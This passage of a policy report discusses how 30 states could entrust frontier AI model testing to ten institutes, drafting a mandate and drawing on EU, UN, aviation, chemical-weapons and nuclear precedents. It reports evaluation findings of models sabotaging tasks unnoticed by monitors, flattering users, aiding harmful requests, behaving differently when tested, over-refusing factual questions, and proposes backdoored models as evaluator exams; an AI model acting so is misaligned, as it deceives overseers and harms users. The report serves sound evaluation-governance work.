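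The weakness is that the group itself judges when it must return to the Council. As EUISS notes, the treaty does not define "major consequences". De Langlois and Ara also read the clause narrowly, arguing that the Council's right to receive reports does not entitle it to change the mandate at will. Article 44 sets no end date and no procedure for removing a group that performs badly.

### Why the EU has not used it

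In 2023 the European Parliament passed a resolution, by 444 votes to 96, stating that Article 44 had never been used and was imprecise about how it would work (Parltrack, *EU Rapid Deployment Capacity, EU Battlegroups and Article 44 TEU*). There is no sign that the Council has used the article since. *Pioneers Wanted* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), by Steven Blockmans and Karsten Meijer, compares three ways for a core group of states to build a European defence union. It does not mention Article 44, but it deals more with permanent arrangements than with single missions.

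The EU has had opportunities to use Article 44. When France intervened in Mali in 2013, the Council gave the intervention full political support, and Tardy thinks Article 44 could have applied if a second country had been willing to join. Nobody proposed using it for the later intervention in the Central African Republic. In 2015 governments discussed using it for a new naval operation, EUNAVFOR MED, but quickly dropped the idea.

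Unanimity is the most obvious reason. Luigi Scazzieri of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, argued in 2022 that an Article 44 mission is not necessarily easier to launch than an ordinary EU mission, because every government still has to agree. States determined to act can form a coalition outside the EU, as eight EU members and Norway did to reduce tensions in the Strait of Hormuz. If they asked for a mandate, they would give up some freedom and get little money in return, since the EU normally covers only about 5% to 10% of a military operation's costs.

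Trust is also a problem, and better drafting would be less likely to solve it. Governments outside the group are afraid to let it act freely, so they ask for tight control, which gives the group less reason to accept a mandate. De Langlois and Ara therefore want the volunteers compensated with freedom of action, money and practical support.

Ten testing institutes could face the same choice. They can already test models for their own governments, so a mandate from the 30 countries has to offer them something more, such as money or the standing to speak for all 30 when they approach a developer. If the mandate brings only meetings and paperwork, the ten will probably prefer to remain a group that acts only for its own members.

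### What the Security Council has to keep

The Security Council has delegated far more dangerous work than AI testing, so lawyers have had to ask how much control it must keep. The international lawyer Danesh Sarooshi gave an influential answer in *The United Nations and the Development of Collective Security* (1999). The Council may delegate its powers to states, but it must keep overall authority and control over how they use them. The recipient also remains bound by its own rules, so a regional organisation that receives powers from the Council still cannot do what its founding treaty forbids. By the same reasoning, a national institute that tests for 30 states would remain bound by the law that created it.

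In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights drew on this work in *Behrami and Saramati* (full text on BAILII). The case concerned KFOR, the NATO-commanded force that the Security Council had authorised states and international organisations to deploy in Kosovo in 1999. One applicant had lost a son to an unexploded cluster munition, and another complained that KFOR had detained him. They argued that the states that had sent the troops were responsible.

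To decide whether the UN was responsible instead, the court asked whether the Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" and delegated only operational command. It found that the Council had, for five reasons:

- The Charter allowed the Council to delegate to states and organisations.
- The power in question was one that the Council could delegate.
- The Council had delegated it in advance and in plain words, so nobody had to infer the delegation.
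- The resolution set out the objectives, the responsibilities and the means with enough precision to limit what the force could do.
- The force's leaders had to report to the Council.

Governments had also kept considerable power over their own soldiers, including the right to withdraw them at any moment. The court thought this compatible with the delegation, because NATO still had effective command of operations and there was no evidence that governments had interfered in the detention. By the same reasoning, delegation to a testing group would be compatible with its members' staff remaining on their governments' payrolls, but not with a minister telling an institute to treat a domestic company leniently.

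The decision has drawn strong criticism. Milanović and Papić (2009), in *As Bad As It Gets*, argue that it is entirely at odds with the established law of responsibility, which usually attributes an act to whoever had effective control over it. An authority can keep the power to end a mission without controlling what a soldier does on a given day. *What's Wrong with Behrami and Saramati?* records similar criticism but notes that British courts have since followed the decision.

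The critics seem right about responsibility. But their objection is much weaker against using the court's list to judge whether a body has delegated its power properly, which is how the 30 states would use it. The list is also fairly easy to satisfy. The Council met it even though a single permanent member could have vetoed a decision to end the mission.

### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission may appoint independent experts, from the AI Act's scientific panel or elsewhere, to evaluate a frontier model on its behalf. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act if the documents it has obtained are insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the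 panel. In either case it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

Article 92 describes access rather vaguely, as being through programming interfaces "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more specific. Depending on the evaluation's purpose, the Commission may ask for the model's weights, its hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. Evaluators can get every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which should make it harder for the developer to learn the test questions.

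The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, welcomed the broad access powers in the draft rules as a useful clarification. A developer might object that Article 92 does not mention weights, and that implementing rules cannot extend the law they implement. But the article's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is probably wide enough to cover weights.

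Developers get some protection in return. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about the developer's own tests and safeguards. The Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, add procedural rights from the EU's rules on market surveillance.

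The developer can also object to an expert who lacks the required independence or skill. To judge independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI provider, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. The references to ownership and governance suggest that an expert can be an organisation as well as a person. Experts must keep business secrets confidential and maintain proper security throughout. The Commission can find them through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or it can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

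Under the regulation, the Commission may end an expert's appointment on three grounds: a change that casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, a failure to protect confidential information, or an objection from the developer that clearly proves the expert unqualified. The regulation does not list bad or late work as a ground, and it sets no date or form for the expert's report. The Commission would presumably cover these matters in the expert's contract. A body of 30 states would be wiser to put them in the mandate, so that every member can see them.

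The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had used Article 92 to evaluate a model, with or without outside experts, so nobody knows how developers will respond to a demand for their weights.

### How much judgement a body may hand over

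EU law also limits how much discretion an institution can delegate. The leading case is *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, which ran the European Coal and Steel Community, had let two private-law bodies manage a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to keep down the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged a demand for payment and won.

The court held that the High Authority could not give the Brussels bodies more power than it had itself, or release them from duties that bound it, such as giving reasons for decisions. It could delegate clearly defined executive powers if it could check their use against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because somebody else would be making its policy choices and it would no longer be truly responsible for them. The EU's Court of Justice applied this limit less strictly in 2014, when it allowed the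 EU's financial markets agency to ban certain trades in an emergency. The legislation closely defined the conditions for a ban, and courts could review what the agency did.

Article 92 appears to respect the limit because the experts test the model, while the Commission decides whether to demand access and what to do about the results. The Commission would probably exceed the limit if it asked an expert to decide whether a model was too dangerous to sell, since that depends on how much risk Europeans should accept in exchange for the model's benefits.

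*Meroni* does not bind a body outside the EU, but the Strasbourg court cited it in *Behrami and Saramati* to support limits on delegation. Milanović and Papić object that it has nothing to do with who is responsible for an act. The principle is still useful to the 30 states, because letting the ten exercise real judgement, rather than buying a service from them, creates the danger it guards against. The ten can reasonably judge which tasks best represent an attack on a hospital network, but the 30 should decide what success rate is alarming and what happens when a model reaches it.

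### Three sources of authority

A group that tests frontier models for others needs authority from three places. The wider body has to decide to entrust it with the work, its members have to agree on how they will do it together, and somebody has to give them access to the models. Kosovo shows how the three fit together:

| Source of authority | The force in Kosovo | Ten institutes testing for 30 states |
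|---|---|---|
| Decision by the wider body | Security Council Resolution 1244 | The mandate |
| Agreement within the group | NATO's chain of command and an agreement with Russia | An agreement on who tests what, who pays and who holds the data |
| Access | An agreement in which Yugoslavia and Serbia let the force into Kosovo | Contracts with developers, or national laws that compel them |

The group's own agreement deals with problems that the wider body may not foresee. Russia's troops in Kosovo stayed under their government's political and military control, so the agreement allowed KFOR's commander to send NATO troops on missions that the Russians refused. Ten institutes could similarly agree that another member would step in when one will not test a model made in its own country. But they could not use their agreement to give the wider body's staff new duties. Blockmans and Meijer describe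 a similar limit in the EU, where states that signed a separate defence treaty could cooperate with the Political and Security Committee but could not make it an organ of that treaty.

A decision by the 30 does not itself give evaluators access, because it binds neither the developers nor a host state outside the body. Even in Kosovo, where the Security Council was using its strongest powers, NATO obtained Yugoslavia's signed agreement the day before the Council adopted the resolution. The Council can impose a force on a state that refuses one, but none of the bodies now discussing AI could impose an evaluation on a developer that refuses.

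A contract can fill the gap as long as the host state allows it. In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to disable two models for everyone, so a foreign institute could have held a valid contract and had nothing to test.

A national law can compel a developer to give evaluators access, but they may use it only for the law's own purposes. Suppose the Commission appointed one of the ten institutes as an expert under Article 92. The institute could examine the model to check compliance with EU law or to investigate risks in the EU. It would owe its findings to the Commission and would have to protect the developer's secrets, so it could not forward everything to the 30. An institute whose contract lets it share results only with its own government could not forward them to the 30 either. Before the ten promise to report anything, they need to check that their terms of access allow it.

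### A model mandate for the 30 states

A mandate for the ten could fit on one page. The version below covers only cyberattacks and assumes that the institutes will obtain access separately.

> **Task.** The 30 members entrust the institutes that accept this mandate in writing (the Group) with testing how well the models described below can carry out cyberattacks, and how well those models' safeguards hold in English, Arabic and Swahili. The Group chooses its methods, and the members decide what to do about the results.

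This makes the delegation explicit and narrow, and requires the institutes' consent. The Group makes the technical judgements, and the members keep the policy choices that an EU institution could not delegate under *Meroni*.

Evaluators who are free to choose their methods should still have to meet standards of rigour. An annex could set these standards using the four criteria that Paskov and colleagues propose for evaluations. Results should be accurate under the test's own conditions and carry over to real use. Other evaluators should be able to get consistent results with the same materials, and other institutions should be able to run the test on their own equipment.

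> The Group tests the most capable general-purpose model of each developer on the members' list, before release where possible. It tests only models to which it has lawful access and tells the members which developers refused access.

A list prevents the Group from testing only the companies that are easiest to deal with. It is also simpler than a legal definition of a frontier model, which would soon be out of date. The members would still have to revise the list as new developers appear. The second sentence is included because the mandate does not give the Group access to developers' models. If three of eight developers refuse access, the members at least learn how much of the market nobody has examined.

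> A model reaches the threshold if, with its safeguards off, it can complete at least half of the tasks of the kind specified in the annex. The Group fixes the test tasks before it sees the model. It uses a 95% confidence interval to report that the model has reached the threshold, that it has not, or that the result is inconclusive.

The members set the threshold at a 50% success rate, and the Group measures models against it. If a model solved 30 of 50 tasks, the Group would have to report that it cannot tell whether the model has reached the threshold, because the interval for that score includes 50%. If the model solved 120 of 200 tasks, its success rate would still be 60%, but the interval would run from about 53% to 67%, so the model would have reached the threshold.

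Without the third answer, "cannot tell", the Group would have to decide for itself whether to risk a false alarm or a missed danger. The members may want to treat that answer as a reason for caution or pay for a larger test. They should set the number of extra rounds of testing beforehand, because adding tasks until the Group gets a clear answer makes a wrong answer more likely.

> Duration. This mandate begins when seven institutes have accepted it. It ends 24 months later unless the members renew it.

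Seven institutes should be enough to share the work if three of the ten decline. De Langlois and Ara advise limiting a mission by time instead of by outcome. This makes even more sense here, because a mandate to test "until models are safe" might never end. The Security Council set up the presence in Kosovo for an initial 12 months, to continue unless the Council decided otherwise. Automatic expiry requires the Group to win support for continuing, but it also lets opponents end useful work by blocking renewal. Members should therefore start discussing renewal well before the last month.

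> The Group sends all members a first report within 30 days and another every six months. It answers any member's request for an update. It informs all members immediately if a model reaches the threshold, if a test causes harm outside the test environment, or if the Group can no longer do the task on these terms.

The 30-day deadline comes from the Kosovo resolution. A report that early would contain few test results, but it would show which developers had agreed to give access and whether the institutes had divided up the work. De Langlois and Ara say that written reports on EU missions are normally made twice a year. The rule that any member can ask for an update comes from Article 44. The list of urgent events replaces that article's undefined term "major consequences", so the Group does not have to guess what the members would consider serious.

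> **Recall.** Only the members may change the task, the list of developers or the threshold. They may replace an institute, or suspend or end the mandate, at any time, including for poor or late work. An institute that loses the mandate stops testing in the members' name and gives up any access it obtained for this purpose.

The first sentence serves the same purpose as the end of Article 44, which sends the group back to the Council when the task has to change. The members' voting rules would determine how easily they could use these powers. The mention of poor or late work fills a gap in the EU's rules for experts. The last sentence needs a matching term in each institute's agreement with a developer, because the developer is not a party to the mandate. Without that term, an institute could keep the model after losing the members' confidence.

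## Choosing the evaluators and checking their results

A mandate to test models thoroughly doesn't ensure that the ten institutes have the skill to do it. Before the 30 states appoint any evaluators, they need to know which ones are competent and who might gain from a particular result. They also need a way to detect wrong results, although most of them employ nobody who could repeat the test.

### State institutes, independent laboratories and companies

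The organisations that test frontier models fall roughly into three kinds:

| | State institutes | Independent laboratories | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Strong where secret knowledge matters, but staff numbers vary widely | Often deep in one or two risks | Know their own models best |
| Access | Through agreements with developers or national law | Mostly at a developer's invitation | Complete for their own models, much less for a rival's |
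| Independence | Free of the company, tied to a government | Good, unless a developer pays them or can drop them | Poor for their own models, mixed for a rival's |
| Security | Can handle classified material | Usually have the least money for it | Already hold the model |

A state institute can call on people cleared to know how nuclear weapons work, who can judge whether a model's advice about them is any good. The institute doesn't profit from the model, but its government may want a national company to do well. American institutes testing OpenAI models and French institutes testing Mistral models both have this problem.

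Independent laboratories, such as Apollo Research in London, which tests models for deception, have had more trouble getting access to models. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed six outside evaluators and could name company or government partners for only two. Access has since improved, and by 2025 OpenAI counted Apollo among its evaluation partners. But a developer can choose a different evaluator next time, so a laboratory with few possible clients has a reason to soften its report of a bad result.

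The case for having the companies run the evaluations is mostly practical. They employ many of the people who can do this work, and they have access to a model throughout its training, whereas an outsider may get a few weeks. They know which instructions and tools bring out a model's best performance. They can also run the tests without the weights leaving their computers.

However, a company loses money when a bad result delays a release, and this can distort the outcome even if its staff don't lie. On a test for dangerous abilities, a team that tries two prompts instead of 50, or gives the model clumsy tools, will, without falsifying anything, get the low score its employer hoped for.

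Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of developers and outside evaluators to keep the companies' knowledge while limiting their influence. They feared that letting developers pick their own evaluators would start a race to the bottom, so the consortium would assign evaluators to each frontier model. It would accredit evaluators separately for different risks, divide the work on each model among several of them, and fix the price of an evaluation. Each evaluator would then recommend approving or rejecting the model. Models behind the frontier would go through established tests that required less exploration, which would free the best evaluators for the newest systems.

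The paper acknowledges that fixing prices might require an exception to American antitrust law, and that it would be hard to hide an evaluator's identity from the developer in such a small field. Membership seems a bigger problem, because the developers would belong to the organisation that assigned their evaluators. There is no sign that anybody founded the consortium. Britain set up a state institute that November, and other governments followed. The 30 states could still adopt the idea of assigning evaluators, as long as they kept the developers out of the decision.

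### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorised manufacturers such as Boeing to do some certification work, with company employees carrying out checks on the agency's behalf. In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that this was not self-certification, because the agency kept strict oversight while using the company's expertise, as Fox Business' *FAA delegated portions of Boeing’s Max Jet review to company* reported.

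Elwell was answering questions about the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS pushed their noses down. Investigators for a House committee found that Boeing had failed to classify the software as critical to safety, according to Good Morning America. They also criticised letting Boeing employees perform the FAA's duties, and found that the agency had sometimes overruled its own technical experts (Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*). The Senate Commerce Committee heard from a whistleblower who had been responsible for testing engines for the FAA while preparing them to pass the same tests.

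FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that a panel of outside safety experts nevertheless found the certification system effective and warned against dismantling it. Both views could be right, because delegation may work well for thousands of routine checks and still fail when the company decides how important something is. Boeing's classification of MCAS led everyone else to pay less attention to the software. An AI company would have similar power if it could decide that a new model was only a minor update and needed no fresh tests. The 30 should keep that decision for themselves if they let companies run any tests.

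The FAA later found a good way to check whether Boeing could be trusted again. In 2019 it had restricted the company's right to issue final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates in alternating weeks so that the agency could compare the results. The results were similar over eight months, according to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*. The FAA (2026) restored Boeing's authority over both types in July.

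A wider body could try something similar by having a company and a state institute take turns testing successive versions of a model. But the FAA has its own inspectors and can keep an aircraft on the ground. The final certificate also largely concerns whether an aircraft matches a design the agency has already approved. A new frontier model is more like a new design, which is where delegation to Boeing went wrong.

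### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Having rivals test each other's models might seem to avoid Boeing's conflict of interest, because a company has no stake in its rival's sales. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's publicly available models through their developer interfaces. Each company relaxed some of its external filters so they would not interrupt the tests. Both published their findings on the same day in August.

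*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise. The evaluators found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the evaluators expected to help simulated users with harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. All the models from both companies except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or go along with their mistaken beliefs.

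OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at protecting secret instructions but generally easier than o3 to persuade to bypass their safeguards. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70% of the questions on tests of factual accuracy. Both companies published favorable and unfavorable results about a competitor, which suggests that rivals can produce useful evaluations.

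They had more trouble comparing the models fairly. Anthropic had built much of its test software for Claude, which made OpenAI's models call tools in an unfamiliar format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts. In a test of whether models could sabotage a task without a monitor noticing, Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences in the models' capability under their test software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. OpenAI's automatic grader also made errors, and in one test of safeguards Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI had allowed for them.

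For these reasons neither company offered precise rankings. The exercise also falls well short of an entrusted evaluation, because the companies chose the tests, examined only models already on sale, and could have stopped at any time. A company testing a rival has reasons to exaggerate its faults, but may also go easy on it in the hope of the same treatment. Leniency would probably become more tempting if five companies tested each other every year.

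Anthropic expects such exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. Bowman and colleagues think that publishing test materials for everyone to use would achieve more. OpenAI wanted more standardised test software, and thought state institutes were especially useful in this area.

### How the OPCW chooses and checks its laboratories

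The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, needs analyses that governments hostile to one another will believe. It entrusts much of this work to national laboratories. In March 2026, it had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries for environmental samples, according to its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). They include laboratories in the United States, Russia, China and Iran.

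To qualify, a laboratory needs outside accreditation for its quality controls. It must also have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests and earned three As, or two As and a B, in its last three. After that, it normally has to take a test every year.

In each test, the OPCW sends out samples containing chemicals unknown to the participants. Under the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), participants have 15 days to report what they find. They must identify each chemical by at least two techniques and attach the supporting data. They gain a point for each chemical they identify correctly and lose one for each they miss. A participant fails the whole test if it reports a chemical that isn't in the sample and couldn't have formed there.

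The OPCW's 58th test ran from October 2025 to March 2026. A South Korean laboratory prepared samples containing seven hidden chemicals, and a Spanish laboratory helped to evaluate the answers. Of the 25 regular participants, 12 got an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D (OPCW, 2026). A Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven chemicals but got a D because its data did not adequately support any of them.

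A designated laboratory that performs badly faces suspension or loses its designation. Either way, the OPCW stops sending it real samples, though the laboratory may still do other work. Four laboratories were under suspension in March 2026, and laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania had recent grades below the standard. Grades make these decisions politically easier because nobody has to persuade diplomats that a particular country's laboratory has got worse.

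The OPCW also checks the work on real samples. Its inspectors divide a sample into eight portions, according to the OPCW's account of sampling. They leave one with the inspected state as a reference, use two on site and keep five in case laboratories elsewhere need them. If a sample is sent abroad, the treaty requires at least two designated laboratories to analyse it. Each laboratory receives three unidentified containers holding the real sample, a control and a blank, according to *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, so it cannot tell which one holds the real sample. The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories worked on a case.

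### What would carry over to AI models

The entrance exam would carry over best to AI. An examiner could train a model with a hidden ability, such as writing malicious code only after the user types a certain phrase. Candidates would get two weeks to find it. Grading would be fairly simple because the examiner knows the answer, and a candidate who missed the ability would have a hard time blaming the test. The 30 states would need separate exams for cyberattacks, biology and other risks, much as the OPCW designates laboratories separately for environmental and biomedical samples. They would also have to replace the exams often, because an evaluator who could draw out the abilities of last year's models may struggle with this year's.

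Exams could open the work to more of the other 20 states. Any laboratory in a member state can seek designation, and OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes a programme that pairs laboratories so their staff can train together. Five laboratories, including some from Kenya and Tanzania, took the 58th test as an ungraded trial. If the ten institutes ran similar trials, a state with two officials today might have a competent team in a few years.

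The 30 could also copy the rule that an answer needs evidence. If an institute reported that a model could break into a hospital network but the institute could not produce the transcript, the members should treat the report like the Hungarian laboratory's seven correct answers.

Sending one model to two institutes is simple in principle because copies of a model are identical, unlike portions of soil. In practice, security would probably require both institutes to work on the developer's computers, and the members would then want proof that both had tested the same version. The developer could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights change, and give it to the members. It would also keep the tested version, as an inspected state keeps its portion of the sample, so that a third institute could settle a dispute later.

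Unmarked samples are harder to arrange. The members could give each institute an older model as a control without identifying it, but the model's answers may reveal which model it is. In the Anthropic tests, the automated judge did not see which model it was grading, except in rare cases where the model identified itself. Evaluators testing an important new release would probably know whose model it was anyway.

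The OPCW's strict rule on false positives should not apply to AI evaluators. A chemical is either in the sample or not, whereas a model may succeed at a task on three attempts out of ten. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. The OPCW's laboratories use established techniques, while AI evaluators are still finding out how much their choice of method affects the result. If an institute could lose its place over one doubtful warning, its staff would learn not to report doubtful warnings.

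### The Network's joint tests

The Network has run three joint exercises to study this. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In the second, in February 2025, members tested two models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the earlier rounds showed that small changes in method "can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

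In July 2025 the members reported their third exercise, the largest up to then. It dealt with AI agents, which use tools and carry out a series of steps by themselves. All the members except the United States took part. They wanted to improve their methods, not to rank models, as *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) also stresses. They therefore replaced the models' names with letters.

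Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The members gave two models about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. France and Kenya wrote new tasks, and six countries translated the material and checked the results in their own languages. The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English cases, slightly more often than in the other languages overall. The best rate for any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In the earlier exercise, which used ordinary conversations, the best rate was about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the drop may not be entirely because agents are harder to make safe.

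Two other models graded the agents' behaviour, and people then checked the grades. One model's grades differed from the human graders' about 23% of the time, and the other's about 28%. How much this distorts the overall rate depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose an agent behaves safely in 40% of cases. If a model misgrades 23% of all cases, always too leniently, the measured rate will be 63%. If its errors are evenly split between lenient and harsh, the measured rate will still be 40%, although nearly a quarter of the individual grades are wrong. In most languages the models graded more leniently than people did, so their errors would not simply cancel out.

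Britain led the part on cyberattacks. Three members, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office, ran two more models on two public sets of hacking tasks. They began with identical settings and ten attempts per task, then each changed different settings. One model's accuracy fell as they raised the temperature, which makes answers more random, while the other's hardly changed. Doubling the text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Changing a single tool or prompt also made little difference.

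The third exercise shows that evaluators can't know beforehand which small changes will matter for a particular model. The models also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A better model might have worked around these faults, but an evaluator who left them in could understate the model's ability. The members treated their conclusions as provisional because this part covered only two models and a few variations.

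### When two evaluators disagree

Suppose two of the ten institutes test the same model on hacking tasks. Each draws its own 100 tasks from the same large pool. The first finds a success rate of 40% and the second 52%. Before anyone accuses the first institute of careless work, the members should ask how big a gap they would expect from the luck of the draw. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is

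√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 100) ≈ 0.070, or 7 percentage points.

If two institutes report rates of 40% and 52% on 100 tasks each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 14 points. The second institute's true rate could therefore be anywhere from 2 points lower than the first's to 26 points higher, so the 12-point gap may be chance. With 400 tasks each, the margin halves to about 7 points. If the rates stayed the same, the members could be fairly sure that the gap was not due to luck alone.

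Having both institutes run the same 100 tasks would cost less than quadrupling the work, and neither could draw an easier set. Suppose the second institute's model succeeds on 14 tasks that the first's fails, the first's succeeds on two that the second's fails, and the results match on the other 84. The gap is still 12 points, but the margin falls to about 7.5 because only the 16 disagreements contribute to it. The members could also read the transcripts for those 16 tasks to see what happened. But a badly chosen set of tasks would mislead both institutes, so the members might want some shared tasks and some separate ones.

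Even a gap that may be due to chance can give the members two different official answers under the mandate sketched earlier, which sets a threshold of 50%. With 100 tasks, the first institute's 95% interval runs from about 30% to just under 50%, so it would report that the model has not reached the threshold. The second's runs from about 42% to 62%, so it would report that it can't tell. The members should decide in advance either to combine the evidence before applying the threshold or to accept the more worrying answer provisionally.

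If the second institute scored higher because it gave the model better tools, running more tasks would not close the gap. Averaging the scores would be a mistake, because a skilled attacker would use the better tools too. The higher score is therefore a better measure of the danger, provided that the transcripts show real successes. The first institute should rerun its tasks with the second's set-up, and if its score rises to match, the set-up explains the gap.

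### The 2026 best-practice document

The Network's members have since agreed on a fuller description of good practice. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is meant for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a computer can grade. Its advice on comparing models, which would help with the two institutes, is that scoring should always follow the same criteria, but prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. A prompt that suits one model may hold another back, as the OpenAI models' trouble with Anthropic's software showed.

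If an evaluator keeps adjusting the settings until the model does well on particular tasks, the score may reflect the evaluator's persistence more than the model's ability. The Network therefore advises dividing the tasks into three groups: a handful, perhaps two to five, for exploring; 70% to 80% for adjusting the settings; and the remaining 20% to 30%, which the evaluator leaves untouched until the final test. These shares are only a rule of thumb, but following them means a good test requires many tasks. If the final test needs 400 tasks and gets 20% of the total, the evaluator needs a pool of 2,000.

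The members also warn that two companies hosting the same model may serve versions that differ noticeably in ability. Evaluators should record which host they used, along with the versions of the model and of their own code. These records may be the most useful evidence for a wider body that has to explain two conflicting results. Evaluators should also compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample, and investigate if their results differ substantially from the developer's.

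The document leaves out much of what the 30 states would want. It does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results, so it does not help them decide what score should cause alarm. It also excludes attacks on a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a novice, and tests of how a model tends to behave. Much of it applies to agents, but the members refer evaluators elsewhere for the special difficulties of testing them, even though their own largest exercise was about agents.

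Even within the document's scope, the members don't know how to measure whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. They also haven't settled whether a version of a test that uses less computing counts as good practice, or which steps an evaluator with little money should take first. The 30 could require their institutes to follow the document, but they would need their own annex for agents and safeguards, which are central to the work under the model mandate.

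### What Euratom and ABACC do for the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Regional inspectorates already do similar work in the EU and South America. European Commission inspectors check nuclear material under the treaty that founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Argentina and Brazil created a joint agency, ABACC, in 1991, after years of nuclear rivalry. ABACC sends inspectors from each country to sites in the other.

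The IAEA's agreements with these inspectorates do not allow it simply to accept their findings. The 1973 agreement with Euratom and its members requires the two sides to avoid needless duplication, but it also requires the IAEA to make independent measurements and observations. Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed a similar agreement in December 1991. The IAEA and the regional inspectorates can therefore share much of the work. Their inspectors may visit a site together and use the same cameras or measuring equipment, as long as the IAEA can satisfy itself that the equipment is genuine and draw its own conclusion from the data.

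This is harder than it sounds. The IAEA has its own inspectors and laboratories, and a body of 30 states that delegated testing because it had no testers can't do the same on that scale. But it could employ perhaps half a dozen specialists who report to all 30 states and don't work for any of the ten institutes. They would get the complete logs and check a random sample of the results, without repeating whole evaluations.

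If an institute has made many errors, checking a small sample of its results will probably reveal at least one. Suppose it reports results for 200 tasks and 20 are wrong. If the specialists pick 20 results at random and can recognise a wrong one, they have about an 89% chance of finding at least one. With 40 results, the chance rises to about 99%. The institute must not know beforehand which results they will pick, and it must keep logs for all 200.

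Reading logs would catch misgraded answers and faulty runs, but it would be less likely to reveal that the institute could have got much more out of the model with better tools. To check that, the specialists would need access to the model so they could run some tests themselves, preferably with tasks the ten had never seen. If the developer refused access, the specialists could at least have a second institute rerun a sample of the tests while they watched.

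Exchanging inspectors, as ABACC does, would also help counter bias from national loyalties. When an American institute tests an American model, a Japanese or Kenyan evaluator could work alongside its staff and sign the result separately. The home institute would provide access and knowledge of the company, and the visitor would have less reason to protect the institute or the company. If the developer's agreement with the American institute ruled this out, the specialists should tell the 30 that the result rests on the home institute's word alone.

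## Reporting duties and secrecy

Even if the ten institutes test a model well, the other 20 states know only what the ten tell them. A reporting duty must specify what a report contains, who receives it, how soon, and which events require one, because a group can exploit whatever the mandate leaves open. If the 30 states wrote only that the group "shall inform members of significant results", the ten could decide what was significant, tell a single ambassador, and wait months before doing so.

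### Periodic reports, requests and urgent notices

The model mandate requires a report every six months, an update whenever a member asks for one, and immediate notice after certain events. The six-monthly report is due even when the group has nothing to report, so members notice if it doesn't arrive. Anthropic voluntarily does something similar, reporting on the risks of its models every three to six months. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company can change the policy behind these reports at any time, so he reads it as a plan rather than a set of commitments.

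Periodic reports also go out of date quickly. Anthropic issued its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. The review assesses Anthropic's models as of 15 July, nearly four months earlier.

Article 44 also allows governments to request news between reports, but a government with two officials may not know what to ask. It would help to have a standing request for the group to say which tests it has finished since its last report and what it found.

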